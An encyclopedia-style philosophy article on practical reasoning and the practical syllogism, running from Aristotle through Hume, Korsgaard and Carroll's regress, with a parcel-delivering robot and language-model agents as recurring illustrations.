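# The practical syllogism and means-end reasoning in artificial agents

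## Reasoning from a goal to an action

Practical reasoning is reasoning that settles what to do. It starts from an agent's goal and a belief about how to achieve it. Philosophers still disagree about whether it ends in an action, a decision, or a judgment about what to do. Aristotle gave the pattern its first well-known form, the practical syllogism, in the fourth century BC. Since the late 1950s, programmers have built systems that at least resemble practical reasoners, including programs that search for a series of steps to a goal and, more recently, language models that write plans in ordinary sentences and operate software tools.

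Most of the issues arise in a simple case. A robot in an office building has to deliver a parcel to Room 12. The room is locked, and the key is in the office drawer. The problem is easy to solve, so anything puzzling about the case is not due to difficulty.

The robot might work out that fetching the key would get the parcel into Room 12, decide to fetch the key, and fetch it. Each of these can happen without the others, though in an ordinary delivery they happen together. If the building manager asks how a parcel could get into Room 12 at night, the robot can work out the answer and rightly stay on its charging dock. It can decide at nine in the morning to fetch the key at four, and do nothing about it until then. It can also fetch the key without working anything out, because somebody programmed it to bring that key along every day.

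The gap between working out what would achieve a goal and deciding to do it is the easier one to miss. "Fetching the key would get the parcel in" is true or false, and the robot, the manager and a burglar can all agree on it. "Fetch the key" is an instruction, which each of them may accept or reject. Breaking down the door would also get the parcel in, and nobody thinks that settles what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a college that can improve its policy only by unanimous vote. One old don resists every change, so killing the don is a necessary means to a better policy. Someone who works this out has made no mistake about the facts. Some philosophers deny that it gives anyone any reason to kill the don, and others allow that there is a reason but think it is vastly outweighed, so neither group concludes that anyone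 should do it.

### Ends, means and states of mind

An end, or goal, is the state of affairs that an agent is trying to bring about, in this case the parcel being in Room 12. A means is an action, or a series of actions, that would bring about the end or help to. The encyclopedia entry instead reserves "end" for actions, such as delivering the parcel. In everyday speech the key itself would count as a means, but for practical reasoning the relevant means is fetching it.

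A means can help achieve a goal, such as delivering a parcel through a locked door, in several ways. Turning the key causes the lock to open. Fetching the key from a drawer does nothing to the parcel, but it meets a precondition for opening the door. Carrying the parcel over the threshold is part of delivering it. A means also doesn't have to be certain to work. Fetching the key is a means of delivering the parcel even though the drawer might hold the wrong key.

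It also matters whether a means is necessary or merely sufficient. If a caretaker with a master key is on duty, the robot can ignore the drawer without inconsistency, but it may not be able to if there is no other way in. Philosophers call an agent instrumentally incoherent if it intends an end, believes that it will reach the end only if it intends a certain means, and at that same time does not intend the means. Under this definition, a dentist who intends to pull a tooth need not intend the pain she knows it will cause, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. She does have to intend to use her instruments. A student starting a doctorate need not yet intend to hand in the final paperwork, so long as she can trust herself to intend it when the time comes.

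Beliefs and intentions differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so someone who believes the key is in the drawer should drop that belief if the drawer turns out to be empty. With an intention, the world is supposed to be changed to fit it. Finding that a parcel is not yet in Room 12 is no reason to drop the intention to deliver it there, and is if anything a reason to start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* illustrates the difference with an architect's blueprint, which guides the construction of a building, and a sketch of a building already finished.

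Desire commits an agent to less than intention does. An agent can want several incompatible things and do nothing about any of them. The American philosopher Donald Davidson explained acting for a reason by two states: a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. His account fits the robot at the drawer, if it has such attitudes, but does not easily fit the robot at nine in the morning, which is not yet doing anything that the two states could explain. Davidson came to see this difficulty and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) recounts, later accepted cases of "pure intending", such as a reviewer who intends to write about a book but has yet to open it. An intention is a settled commitment to do something, which resists reconsideration and guides further planning. Even an agent's strongest desire at a given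 moment need not be an intention, since a man may want a cigarette more than anything else without having decided to smoke.

Theoretical reasoning determines what is true, including what would achieve a goal. When the robot works out that the key would get the parcel in, its reasoning is theoretical, even though it is entirely about actions. Reasoning is practical in the full sense when it settles what to do.

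### Planning programs and language-model agents

Computer scientists formalize this reasoning as a planning problem, which consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of operators. An operator formally describes an action by its preconditions and effects. A solution is a series of operators that leads from the initial state to a state in which the goal holds. In the parcel problem, the robot begins at its dock with the parcel on board, Room 12 locked and the key in the drawer. Taking the key requires the robot to be at the drawer, and its effect is that the robot has the key. Unlocking the room requires the robot to be at the door with the key. One solution is to go to the office, take the key, go to Room 12, unlock it, go in and set the parcel down.

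Making a plan does not move the robot. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute and warned readers not to confuse applying an operator with executing its associated routine. Applying an operator changes the program's model of the world during planning, while executing the routine moves the robot. A program could solve the parcel problem many times and still leave the parcel at the dock. Something has to pass the finished plan to the motors, and it is debatable whether that step counts as a decision or is only wiring.

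A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and often to write out intermediate steps before it answers. By itself it only produces text. Given the parcel problem, it may write that the robot should fetch the key, but the key stays where it is. The model becomes an agent when other software treats part of its output as commands. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this arrangement. The developer lists the available operations, or tools. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details, for instance a request to move to the office. Ordinary code carries out the operation and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the loop repeats until the model stops making requests.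 The OECD's definition, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, covers any system that senses its surroundings and acts on them partly by itself to pursue particular goals, using tools where it needs them.

Robots like the parcel robot now exist. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) ran language models in such a loop on a small wheeled robot, whose jobs included finding a package and bringing butter to someone in an office. At each turn the model received the latest images and maps, reasoned about the next step and picked one high-level action, such as driving to a point on the map. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks on average, against 95 per cent for people steering the robot with the same tools. Those scores are now out of date. In July 2026 Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, reported that newer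 models could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they gave high-level commands to a ready-made controller, though they mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly. One test isolated planning by giving the model a map of an L-shaped hallway but no camera, and requiring all its commands in advance. The language model's main job in such robots is therefore choosing what to do next, which is the part that philosophers care about.

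### Three questions

Three questions have been central to the history of the subject, and the first is what practical reasoning concludes in. On the narrowest view it concludes in a judgment, for example that the robot ought to fetch the key, which already goes beyond judging that fetching the key would work. Other philosophers say that it concludes in an intention, and others again that it can conclude in the action itself, a position often credited to Aristotle, though some dispute this. Weakness of will illustrates the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who goes on reading a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should get back to a conference paper. If reasoning ends in judgment, this person finished reasoning and failed at something else, but if it ends in intention, they did not finish reasoning. The view that reasoning ends in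 action faces a similar difficulty. If a robot settles on fetching the key but cannot move because a wheel is jammed, it seems to have had bad luck, and it is odd to say that its reasoning is incomplete.

A further question is whether practical reasoning differs in kind from theoretical reasoning. Perhaps all the reasoning in the parcel case consists in finding out what is true, and the goal supplies motivation that is not part of the reasoning. Direction of fit gives this view some support, because it is hard to see how a process for getting the facts right could by itself produce a state whose function is not to report facts. But theoretical reasoning also has norms, about what one ought to believe. On this view, both kinds weigh reasons to settle a question, so it would be arbitrary to count only one of them as reasoning. For anyone building a robot, the question is whether a system that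 knows which actions would achieve which results needs anything more than a connection to the motors.

The remaining question is what would show that a machine reasons practically at all.

### Why the right action is not enough

Suppose that the robot goes to the office, takes the key, unlocks Room 12 and leaves the parcel there. It may have reasoned from the end to the means, but an observer could not tell this from watching the delivery, because other processes could produce the same movements. The robot may have a habit of going to the drawer before every delivery, even if Room 12 is already open. It may be using a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each situation with a movement. Or it may be replaying steps that a technician wrote out yesterday.

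Block's 1981 philosophical paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a well-known precursor of the lookup table. It imagines programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. The machine takes the first sentence typed to it, finds the listed conversations that begin that way, picks one at random and types its next line. It repeats this process with the whole conversation so far each time it receives a reply. The machine would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed, but in Block's view it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence it displays is that of the programmers. Block extended the example to a robot, arguing that sense organs can pass on only a finite number of distinguishable inputs in a finite time. In the paper's counterpart to the copied plan, a man looks like a genius by playing two chess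 grandmasters at once and relaying each one's moves to the other.

Block's argument concerned intelligence in general, and not everyone accepts it. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. Nobody could build Block's table, but a technician could type the parcel robot's table in an afternoon, because it covers only one building with a few dozen rooms and one drawer. Leaving Room 12 unlocked would expose a robot acting from mere habit, because it would still go to the office. This test would not expose a robot whose table had an extra line for unlocked doors.

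Luck can also produce the right result, so a count of completed tasks can rank a lucky run above a better-reasoned one. In one task set by Sharrock and colleagues, the robot could travel at most four metres per command, so the model had to break a long route into legs. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in 60 per cent of its runs. The researchers attributed this to luck: the models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target, even through walls, and the failed attempts let the robot drift round a corner until the kitchen came within range. In another task, the same model correctly suspected which bag held the butter and tried to get a closer look, but it lost its bearings and gave up, which counted as a failure.

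An agent's behaviour does not settle what its goal is, any more than it settles its method. When a dog is near unattended food, an observer can assume the dog's goal and infer its beliefs from what it does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with language models both the goals and the beliefs are often uncertain, so many combinations fit the same behaviour. A robot on its way to the office may be going to fetch the key, or it may have the office recorded as the parcel's destination. Conversation provides even less evidence. A model that writes first that it will fetch the key and later that no key is needed has contradicted itself, but if it takes no actions, an observer cannot use its behaviour to decide which statement to believe.

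Looking inside a machine may not show why it acted. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports experiments in a simulated grid, which found that information researchers can read out of a model's internal states need not govern what the model does. An engineer might find both the goal and the key's location recorded inside the parcel robot and still not know whether either had caused it to go to the drawer.

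## Aristotle's practical syllogism

In chapter 7 of *De Motu Animalium*, Aristotle asks why thinking sometimes leads to action and sometimes does not, and the practical syllogism is part of his answer. A syllogism is an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises, as in "all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal". Anyone who thinks both premises together sees at once that Socrates is mortal. Aristotle proposes that two premises of a suitable kind lead to an action in much the same way.

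According to *Is There Anything Logically Distinctive About Practical Syllogisms?*, Aristotle discusses the subject only in short passages of *De Motu Animalium*, *On the Soul* and the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He never used the phrase "practical syllogism". Vigo (2010), in *La concepción aristotélica del silogismo práctico*, points out that the closest wording, in the *Ethics*, is grammatically ambiguous. It may mean syllogisms about what to do, or syllogisms that contain the starting points of what to do. *De Motu* is a treatise of about twenty pages on how the soul moves the body, not a work of ethics or logic, and it covers every animal that can move itself, from people down to insects.

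### Four examples

Aristotle writes that the premises of action are "of the good and of the possible". A premise of the good concerns what the agent wants or ought to do. A premise of the possible concerns something within the agent's reach that would satisfy the want or the "ought". He does not label the premises in his examples, but they sort roughly as follows:

| Example | Premise of the good | Premise of the possible | Result |
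|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Every man ought to walk | I am a man | He walks |
| House | I ought to make something good | A house is something good | He makes a house |
| Cloak | I need a covering, and I ought to make what I need | A cloak is a covering | He makes a cloak |
| Drink | I want to drink | This is drink | He drinks |

The word "possible" fits the walking example badly, because "I am a man" means only that the rule applies to the man, not that he is able to walk. Aristotle adds a twin example in which no man should walk and the man stays where he is, so keeping still can be a result too. He also remarks that nobody dwells on a premise as obvious as "I am a man", so someone who thinks that walking is good for people sets off without considering it.

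In the house example, the premise "a house is something good" identifies one thing the man could make that would meet the demand, though it might look like another premise of the good. Many other things, such as a ship, would also meet the demand, so a house is a sufficient means but not a necessary one. The same is true of the cloak, since a blanket is also a covering.

Aristotle gives drinking as an example of acting without reflection. A thirsty animal sees water and drinks, with desire taking the place of inquiry. Of his examples, this one most plainly applies to animals other than people.

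### Working back from the end

Aristotle discusses the example of the cloak (a coat in some translations) at greatest length. A man needs a covering, and a cloak is a covering, so he needs a cloak. He ought to make what he needs, so he ought to make a cloak. Aristotle then says that the conclusion, "I must make a cloak", is an action. But the man has not yet worked out where to begin, so he keeps reasoning. If there is to be a cloak, there must first be B, and if there is to be B, there must first be A. He can do A now, and he does it at once.

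Aristotle doesn't specify what A and B stand for. B might be cut cloth, and A might be fetching the shears. The man then reasons from the cloak back to the shears and acts in the opposite order, starting with the shears. The parcel robot could reason the same way, from the parcel in Room 12 back to the key.

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes this backward search more fully and calls it deliberation. A doctor takes healing as the end, and an orator takes persuasion, and each deliberates only about the means. If several means would work, they look for the easiest and best. If only one would, they ask how to bring it about, then how to bring about what that requires, until they reach a "first cause" that they can produce themselves. They discover this step last and carry it out first. Aristotle compares the method to analysing a construction in geometry, where one supposes the figure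 is already drawn and works back to something one knows how to draw. A textbook of artificial intelligence claims that a program from the 1950s implemented Aristotle's method.

The search can also fail. Aristotle writes that people give up if they need money for a project and cannot get it. Price (2016), in *Choice and Action in Aristotle*, separates two cases. If the end itself is out of reach, this deliberation is over. If only one means is out of reach, the agent can go back and try another. Aristotle does not say this explicitly, but it fits his remark about comparing several means. He also counts as possible whatever our friends could do for us, since the initiative would still be ours.

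For Aristotle, deliberation does not choose the end, nor does it establish particular facts, such as whether this is bread or whether it is properly baked, which people judge by perception. If people deliberated about everything, he says, they would go on for ever. His claim that nobody deliberates about ends does not rule out questioning them. A doctor takes healing for granted when acting as a doctor, and as Price observes, someone who works out what reaching an end would involve may come to doubt that it is a good idea.

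Deliberation stops when the agent has traced the matter back to something he can do himself, and he then makes a choice. Aristotle defines choice as deliberate desire for things in our own power. We can wish for immortality, or for a certain athlete to win, but we cannot choose either. We wish to be healthy, and choose what will make us healthy. Choice is the origin of action, and its own origin is desire together with reasoning towards an end. The *Ethics* therefore puts choice between reasoning and action, a step that the *De Motu* chapter leaves out, and much of the scholarly dispute is about how to fit the two accounts together.

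### "Straightway"

In *On the Soul (de anima)*, Aristotle instead divides the premises into universal and particular. The universal premise says that a certain kind of person should do a certain kind of act. The particular premise says that this is an act of that kind and I am a person of that kind. Aristotle thinks that the particular premise starts the movement, or else that both do, with the universal one staying more at rest. This is plausible, since a man can believe for years that sweet things are worth tasting and only get up when he sees a cake. This division does not match the one in *De Motu*, where "I need a covering" is a premise of the good but is not universal.

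Aristotle uses the distinction mainly in the *Ethics*, to explain weakness of will. A man may know that dry food is good for everyone, that he is a man, and that food of a certain sort is dry. If he does not know that the food in front of him is of that sort, or knows it but is not using that knowledge, he can act against what he knows in general. Animals cannot be weak-willed in this way, because they have no universal judgements, only imagination and memory of particular things.

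The same chapter has the clearest statement of how premises lead to action. If everything sweet ought to be tasted, and this is sweet, then a man who is able to act and whom nothing prevents must at once act accordingly. In *De Motu*, a man "straightway" walks or "straightway" makes a house. Price takes this to mean that neither a delay nor a further cause comes between the premises and the start of the action, though the house itself takes time to build.

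Aristotle claims that action follows straightway if nothing prevents it, and the strength of this claim depends on what counts as prevention. A broken leg that prevents a walk is no objection to the theory. But if a contrary desire also counts as prevention, then any failure to act is compatible with the theory, and the claim is much weaker. Aristotle does seem to let desire interfere. In his example of the sweet food, the man holds an opinion that he should avoid it, but he eats it because of his appetite. Aristotle's claim is best read as describing what normally happens, though he still has to explain each exception.

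Desire is a large part of why thinking sometimes leads to action and sometimes does not. Aristotle points out that someone who knows medicine is not necessarily healing anybody. Thought never produces movement without some form of desire, but desire can produce movement that goes against calculation.

### The dispute over the conclusion

Martha Nussbaum, who edited *De Motu* in 1978, and the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in her book *Intention*, both take Aristotle to mean that practical reasoning concludes in an action. The text supports their reading, since Aristotle says this repeatedly in the chapter and adds that it is clear. Anscombe also relied on a line in the *Ethics* about practical truth. According to Casanova's *Una reconsideración del De Motu Animalium y el silogismo práctico*, she held that an agent makes a decision true by carrying it out. Casanova replies that vicious people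 carry out their decisions too, so this cannot be what is special about practical truth.

The cloak passage both supports this reading and raises a problem for it. Aristotle states outright that the conclusion is an action. But the conclusion he gives is "I must make a cloak", which looks like a thought, and the man still has to work out steps B and A before he moves. If "action" means cutting and sewing, Aristotle has put it too early in the sequence.

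The Greek text of the passage has changed since Nussbaum's edition. Forty-seven manuscripts survive, descended from two ancestors in late antiquity. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Aristotle De motu animalium*, the modern printed editions before Oliver Primavesi's all relied on one of the two branches. Primavesi used both, and his text differs from Nussbaum's in 120 places, dozens of which matter philosophically. In one of them, the cloak example, Nussbaum's text has the man conclude "I should make a cloak", while Primavesi's has "he makes a cloak", followed by the sentence that calls "I should make a cloak" an action. The new reading brings the thought and the deed closer together, but it does not prove that they are the same, since Aristotle might be stating the outcome first and then going back over the steps.

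Casanova denies that *De Motu* can show anything about the conclusion of practical reasoning. The treatise is about what all animals have in common, and other animals do not deliberate, so on this view its "premises" and "conclusions" are metaphors. Casanova holds that real deliberation ends in a judgment and compares it to a court, where the judge weighs the arguments and reaches a judgment, an honest judge then decides accordingly, and officials seize any property only after that. Casanova also cites weakness of will as confirmation. A man knows that he should get up at a set time and that the time has come, and concludes that he should get up. Then he tells himself that he is too tired and can make an exception, and stays in bed. If the conclusion were the act of getting up, he would never have drawn it.

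That argument is weaker than it looks. Aristotle compares weak-willed people to drunks who recite the verses of Empedocles, a philosopher-poet, and says that using the right words proves nothing. A defender of Nussbaum can say that the man in bed has only said the words of the conclusion without drawing it. Casanova accepts the comparison, but thinks it describes a man who has drawn the conclusion and grasps it poorly. Aristotle also links premises to immediate action outside the zoology, in the *Ethics* example of the sweet food. The cloak example is an even greater problem for Casanova. It comes before Aristotle's remarks about acting without reasoning, and a man who works out that a cloak requires B and that B requires A is plainly reasoning.

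Klaus Corcilius also thinks that the syllogism in *De Motu* is an analogy, but one that specifically identifies what triggers a movement rather than listing the agent's reasons. His *Two Jobs for Aristotle's Practical Syllogism?* (2009) argues against the common assumption that a single syllogism explains both animal movement and human deliberation. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), develops the alternative that a desire and the perception of something that would satisfy it set an animal moving, just as two premises make a thinker accept a conclusion. Morel's *Practical syllogism in context* (2008) similarly argues that the action follows by physical rather than logical necessity. Vigo uses "practical syllogism" only for this final stage before movement and calls the search for means a "deliberative syllogism".

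On Corcilius's reading, the conclusion is an action because a movement takes the place of the conclusion in the analogy. He holds that the agent deliberates only in the cloak example, but that the trigger there is the same as in the others. On his view, deliberation is just a more demanding way of finding something to pursue. The order of the passage is awkward for this view, and for any other on which deliberation has to finish before the syllogism starts, because the man reaches "I must make a cloak" first and works out the steps afterwards. Corcilius could reply that the real trigger is A, which the man does at once, but A is not what Aristotle calls the conclusion. Price adds that Aristotle distinguishes premises that people stop to consider from premises that they pass over, which would be odd if human agents did not really think in premises at all.

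Price himself holds that the syllogism records the result of deliberation. Deliberating may involve dead ends, comparisons and second thoughts, but the syllogism keeps only the chain that connects the chosen act to the end. It shows what the agent is going to do, for what purpose, and by what steps. In people, drawing the conclusion begins the action. Price imagines calling on a friend who is working at a desk on drawings and calculations, and who asks him to come back later because he is making a cloak in a new style. What the friend says is true, though he has not touched any cloth. In the same way, the man who concludes that he must make a cloak has stopped asking whether to make one, and working out steps B and A is already part of making it.

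This reading fits the cloak passage better than the others do, because it explains why a thought can count as an action and why more thinking comes after it. It does so by stretching "action" to include planning. Price admits that judging that one should do something sounds nothing like doing it, and he connects the two through choice. In the right circumstances, judging that I should make a cloak brings with it choosing to make one, and the action begins with that choice. He also holds that the conclusion is the action only when nothing goes wrong. Paralysis could stop a man who has just concluded that he should make a cloak, much as the jammed wheel stopped the robot. Price answers that such an obstacle, once it is evident, cancels or suspends the conclusion. But the man may still think that he should make a cloak, and wish that he could.

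## Hume on desire and reason, and his critics

Aristotle thought reasoning and desire could conflict, as they do in a man who eats sweet food he thinks he should avoid. The Scottish philosopher David Hume denied this in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that reason alone can never motivate an action, and that it can never oppose a passion, his word for any desire or emotion.

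### Hume's argument

Hume recognises two kinds of reasoning. One compares ideas, as in mathematics, and the other uses experience to discover causes and effects. Mathematics affects what we do only by informing our judgments about causes and effects. For example, a merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts.

Causal reasoning changes what people do. According to Hume, the prospect of pleasure or pain from something makes a person want it or want to avoid it, and this feeling spreads to whatever would cause or prevent it. People discover those connections by reasoning, and if they discover different ones, they act differently. But learning that one thing causes another has no effect on someone who cares about neither. A visitor who doesn't care whether the parcel arrives can learn where the key is and feel no urge to fetch it. Hume concludes that the impulse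 to act comes from passion, and that reason only directs it.

Hume's second claim, that reason cannot oppose a passion, follows from the first. Only a contrary impulse could hold back a passion. If reason could supply one, it could also produce an action when no passion opposed it, which Hume has just argued it cannot do. This is why he says that reason is, and ought only to be, "the slave of the passions".

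Hume thinks that when people feel they are resisting temptation by reason, they are mistaking a calm passion for reason. They make this mistake because calm passions, such as kindness to children and the general desire for what is good, can direct a person's conduct while producing hardly any feeling, and reasoning produces hardly any feeling either. On his view, what we call strength of mind is calm passions prevailing over violent ones.

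Hume also has an argument that does not depend on what motivates people. A passion, he writes, does not represent anything, any more than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. To be contrary to reason is to misrepresent something, so no passion can be contrary to reason. He extends this to actions later in the *Treatise*, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. Reason discovers what is true or false, and actions are neither. He uses this to argue that morality, which influences conduct, cannot come from reason alone.

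For Hume, reasoning about what to do can therefore go wrong in only two ways, both of which involve a false belief. In his example, a person who sees a fruit from a distance may wrongly believe that it is delicious, or may choose a way of reaching it that will not work. A preference that depends on neither error is beyond rational criticism, even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger.

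Hume's comparison of having a passion to being tall is the weakest part of his argument, since a desire for a fruit is about the fruit, but being tall is not about anything. Later followers of Hume usually rely on direction of fit instead, which allows a desire to be about something without being true or false.

### The belief-desire model

Davidson's 1963 account of acting for a reason, which pairs a favourable attitude with a belief, is the best-known modern descendant of Hume's. Davidson added that the pair must cause the action, because someone can have a good reason for doing something and do it for a different one. In 1987 Michael Smith argued that every such pair must include a desire, because to act for a reason is to have a goal, and having a goal has the direction of fit of a desire, not of a belief. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* examines the two ideas behind this argument, that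 actions aim at goals and that a desire is a disposition to act.

The model gives the following explanation of the parcel robot's trip to the drawer, if the robot has desires and beliefs:

1. The robot wants the parcel to be in Room 12.
2. It believes that fetching the key would help to get the parcel there.
3. Other things being equal, this desire and this belief together cause it to fetch the key.

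The third line is an effect of the two states, not a proposition that follows from the first two lines. "Other things being equal" allows for jammed wheels and for stronger desires, such as a desire to stay on the charger. If the robot learns that Room 12 is open, it loses the belief, and if somebody cancels the delivery, it loses the desire. In either case, it stays where it is. Programmers later built software around beliefs and desires of this kind, adding intentions as a separate state.

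Some philosophers, including Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard, think that wanting an end cannot by itself explain being motivated to take the means. On their view, the agent must also be able to respond to a norm of reason that does not depend on its desires. Finlay (2023), in *Motivation to the Means*, replies that wanting something consists in being motivated to make it so, and that this motivation consists in mental activity aimed at bringing it about. If so, wanting a parcel delivered already includes being motivated towards the means, and a robot with no tendency to do anything about the parcel would not want it delivered.

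### Something wanted or something good

Aristotle's premise of the good can express a desire ("I want to drink") or a claim about what one ought to do ("every man ought to walk"), but Hume's account requires only a desire. Hume allows that people have a general desire for what is good, but he counts it as one calm passion among others, and he thinks people often knowingly act against their own interest.

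A Humean can therefore hold that an agent can work out the means to an end without any view about whether the end is good. O'Connell (2023), in *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought*, calls this the "Theoretical Conception" and argues that it cannot explain how agents identify means to their ends. On the alternative view, the content of the thought that one action is a means to another depends partly on the agent's reasons for acting, because those reasons show what the agent takes to be good about the end. O'Connell concludes that agents must see their final ends as good in themselves to work out the means to them, and presents this as a challenge to models that require only a desire or preference.

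The parcel case gives this some plausibility. Throwing the parcel through the window of Room 12 would put it in the room, but no one who understands the point of a delivery would regard that as a way of delivering a vase. Whether an action counts as a means seems to depend on why the delivery is worth making. A Humean can answer that the end was under-described, and that the sender wants an unbroken vase in Room 12. This answer requires a more detailed desire but no belief that anything is good.

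Some people also reason well towards ends they think are bad. A man who has resolved to give up smoking, and sees nothing good in another cigarette, may work out which shop is still open and whether he can get there in time. Wallace (2001) argues that there is no general reason why agents cannot commit themselves to ends they do not really endorse. O'Connell could say that the smoker sees some good in the cigarette, perhaps relief. That may be true of most smokers, but assuming it in every case makes "seeing the end as good" hard to distinguish from wanting it.

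### Korsgaard's objection

Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) argues that Hume cannot even account for the requirement to take the means to one's ends. A requirement can guide people only if they could fail to meet it. Suppose the robot wants the parcel delivered and knows that it needs the key, but stays on its dock. Hume can say that it has a false belief or that it wants something else more, but neither is a failure to reason from the end to the means. If an agent's end is whatever it wants most, and what it wants most is whatever it pursues, it can never fail to pursue its end.

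There do seem to be such failures, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from John Broome. A man knows his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. He has no false beliefs, yet he is clearly irrational. Conversely, a driver bound for Memphis stays on Interstate 95 North because he wrongly believes it leads there. He has made one of Hume's two errors, but his intentions fit his beliefs.

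A Humean can reply that inefficient and incoherent agents do violate the requirement, and that the belief-desire model can describe them. If a desire is a disposition, it can exist without showing itself every time, just as a fragile glass can survive a fall. For example, a woman might book a dentist's appointment, take the morning off and drive to the surgery, then sit in her car until the appointment has passed. Her earlier steps are still evidence that she wanted the treatment. This answers the charge that violations are impossible, but it does not explain why sitting in the car is a mistake and not merely unusual behaviour for someone with that desire, which is the harder part of Korsgaard's challenge.

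Finlay rejects the requirement itself. *Against All Reason?* argues that we must be able to reasonably expect people to comply with it and that they must be able to violate it, and finds no interpretation that meets both conditions. On this view, the man on the windowsill cannot really intend to live.

Hume himself may not have believed that rationality requires us to take the means to our ends. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* notes that people often attribute to him, perhaps wrongly, the view that practical rationality consists only of this requirement. Korsgaard and others read him as a sceptic about practical reason altogether, because he holds that only beliefs are open to rational criticism.

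Korsgaard's own account follows Immanuel Kant, who wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, so far as reason decides his actions. The qualification allows for people who fail to will the means. For Korsgaard, willing an end is committing oneself to realising it, so an agent who neglects the means breaks its own commitment. She also holds that to will an end is to see it as in some way good, and that no one can be required to take the means to an end unless there are norms about which ends to adopt. The smoker is a problem for this view because he can be efficient or inefficient about getting a cigarette he sees no reason to have. Korsgaard also argues that someone who was always diverted by idleness or timidity would have no will at all. That may be so, but it doesn't show that an agent has a reason not to be diverted once.

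### Carroll's regress

A dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 suggests that the requirement to take the means cannot simply be one more thing that the agent wants or believes. The Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but he declines to accept (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles persuades him to accept (C) that if A and B are true, Z must be true, but the Tortoise still declines to accept Z. Achilles can then offer "if A, B and C are true, Z must be true", and so on for ever. Adding premises does not help, because the Tortoise never draws an inference from the premises he accepts. Engel (2004), in *Dummett, Achilles and the Tortoise*, reports Gilbert Ryle's conclusion that knowing a rule of inference is knowing how to do something, not accepting a further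 proposition.

The same thing can happen with ends. Suppose the robot's memory holds the goal of getting the parcel into Room 12 and the belief that it must fetch the key, but its software has no procedure for turning the two into a command. An engineer adds a second goal, to take the means to its goals. Fetching the key would now serve both goals, but the robot still does not move. A third goal, to pursue the second, would not help either. The robot needs a procedure that takes a goal and a belief about means and produces a command to take the means. This procedure has to operate on the robot's goals and beliefs, so it cannot just be another goal or belief.

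Peter Railton used this regress in 1997 against people who ask why they should be practically rational at all. He argued that they are already asking whether being rational would serve their ends, and that their commitment to serving their ends cannot be just another end they could drop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the commitment might instead be a capacity they exercise, and that they can still ask why they should exercise it. James Dreier argued in 2001 that nobody could give reasons to a person who refused to draw inferences from ends to means, and concluded that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones. His conclusion goes too far, because that person's refusal would not limit what there is reason to do, just as the Tortoise's refusal to draw inferences does not limit what there is evidence for.

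Simon Blackburn used a practical version of the Tortoise to defend Hume. The Tortoise can accept any number of considerations in favour of an action and still not be moved to act. Blackburn takes this to show that something other than reason has to move him. In *A Majestade da Razão*, Blackburn (2013) adds that when we call one thing a reason for another, we endorse a movement of the mind from the first to the second, for instance from an aim and a belief about means to a plan. He doubts that the irrationality of neglecting the means to one's aims gives ethics any new support.

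Taking the means to one's ends must therefore work as a rule that the agent follows. This is a problem for a Humean who treats the rule as another desire, and for anyone who hopes to move the agent by adding another fact about what it ought to do. The regress does not imply that practical reasoning differs in kind from theoretical reasoning, because Carroll's original Tortoise was reasoning about triangles. It also leaves open what following a rule involves. The engineer's procedure would make the robot conform to the rule, but a falling stone conforms to the law of gravity without following it. Korsgaard's objection suggests that a follower must at least be able to get the rule wrong. But following the rule cannot depend on first judging that it applies, because that judgment would be another premise.

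### Coherence and bad ends

Most philosophers agree that something is wrong with an instrumentally incoherent agent, such as the man on the windowsill, but they disagree about exactly what rationality requires of him. There are two main formulations:

- **Narrow scope:** if you intend the end and believe that you must intend the means, rationality requires you to intend the means.
- **Wide scope:** rationality requires you either to intend the means, or to give up the end, or to give up the belief.

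The difference matters when the end is bad. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If he ought to do whatever rationality requires, the narrow formulation implies that he ought to intend the murder. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because the ruler would create a justification for killing just by forming an intention. The wide formulation avoids this result, since he can satisfy it by giving up his intention to stay in power. Way argues in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* that three serious objections to this approach depend on an assumption about what kind of reason supports the requirement, and that its defenders can reject that assumption.

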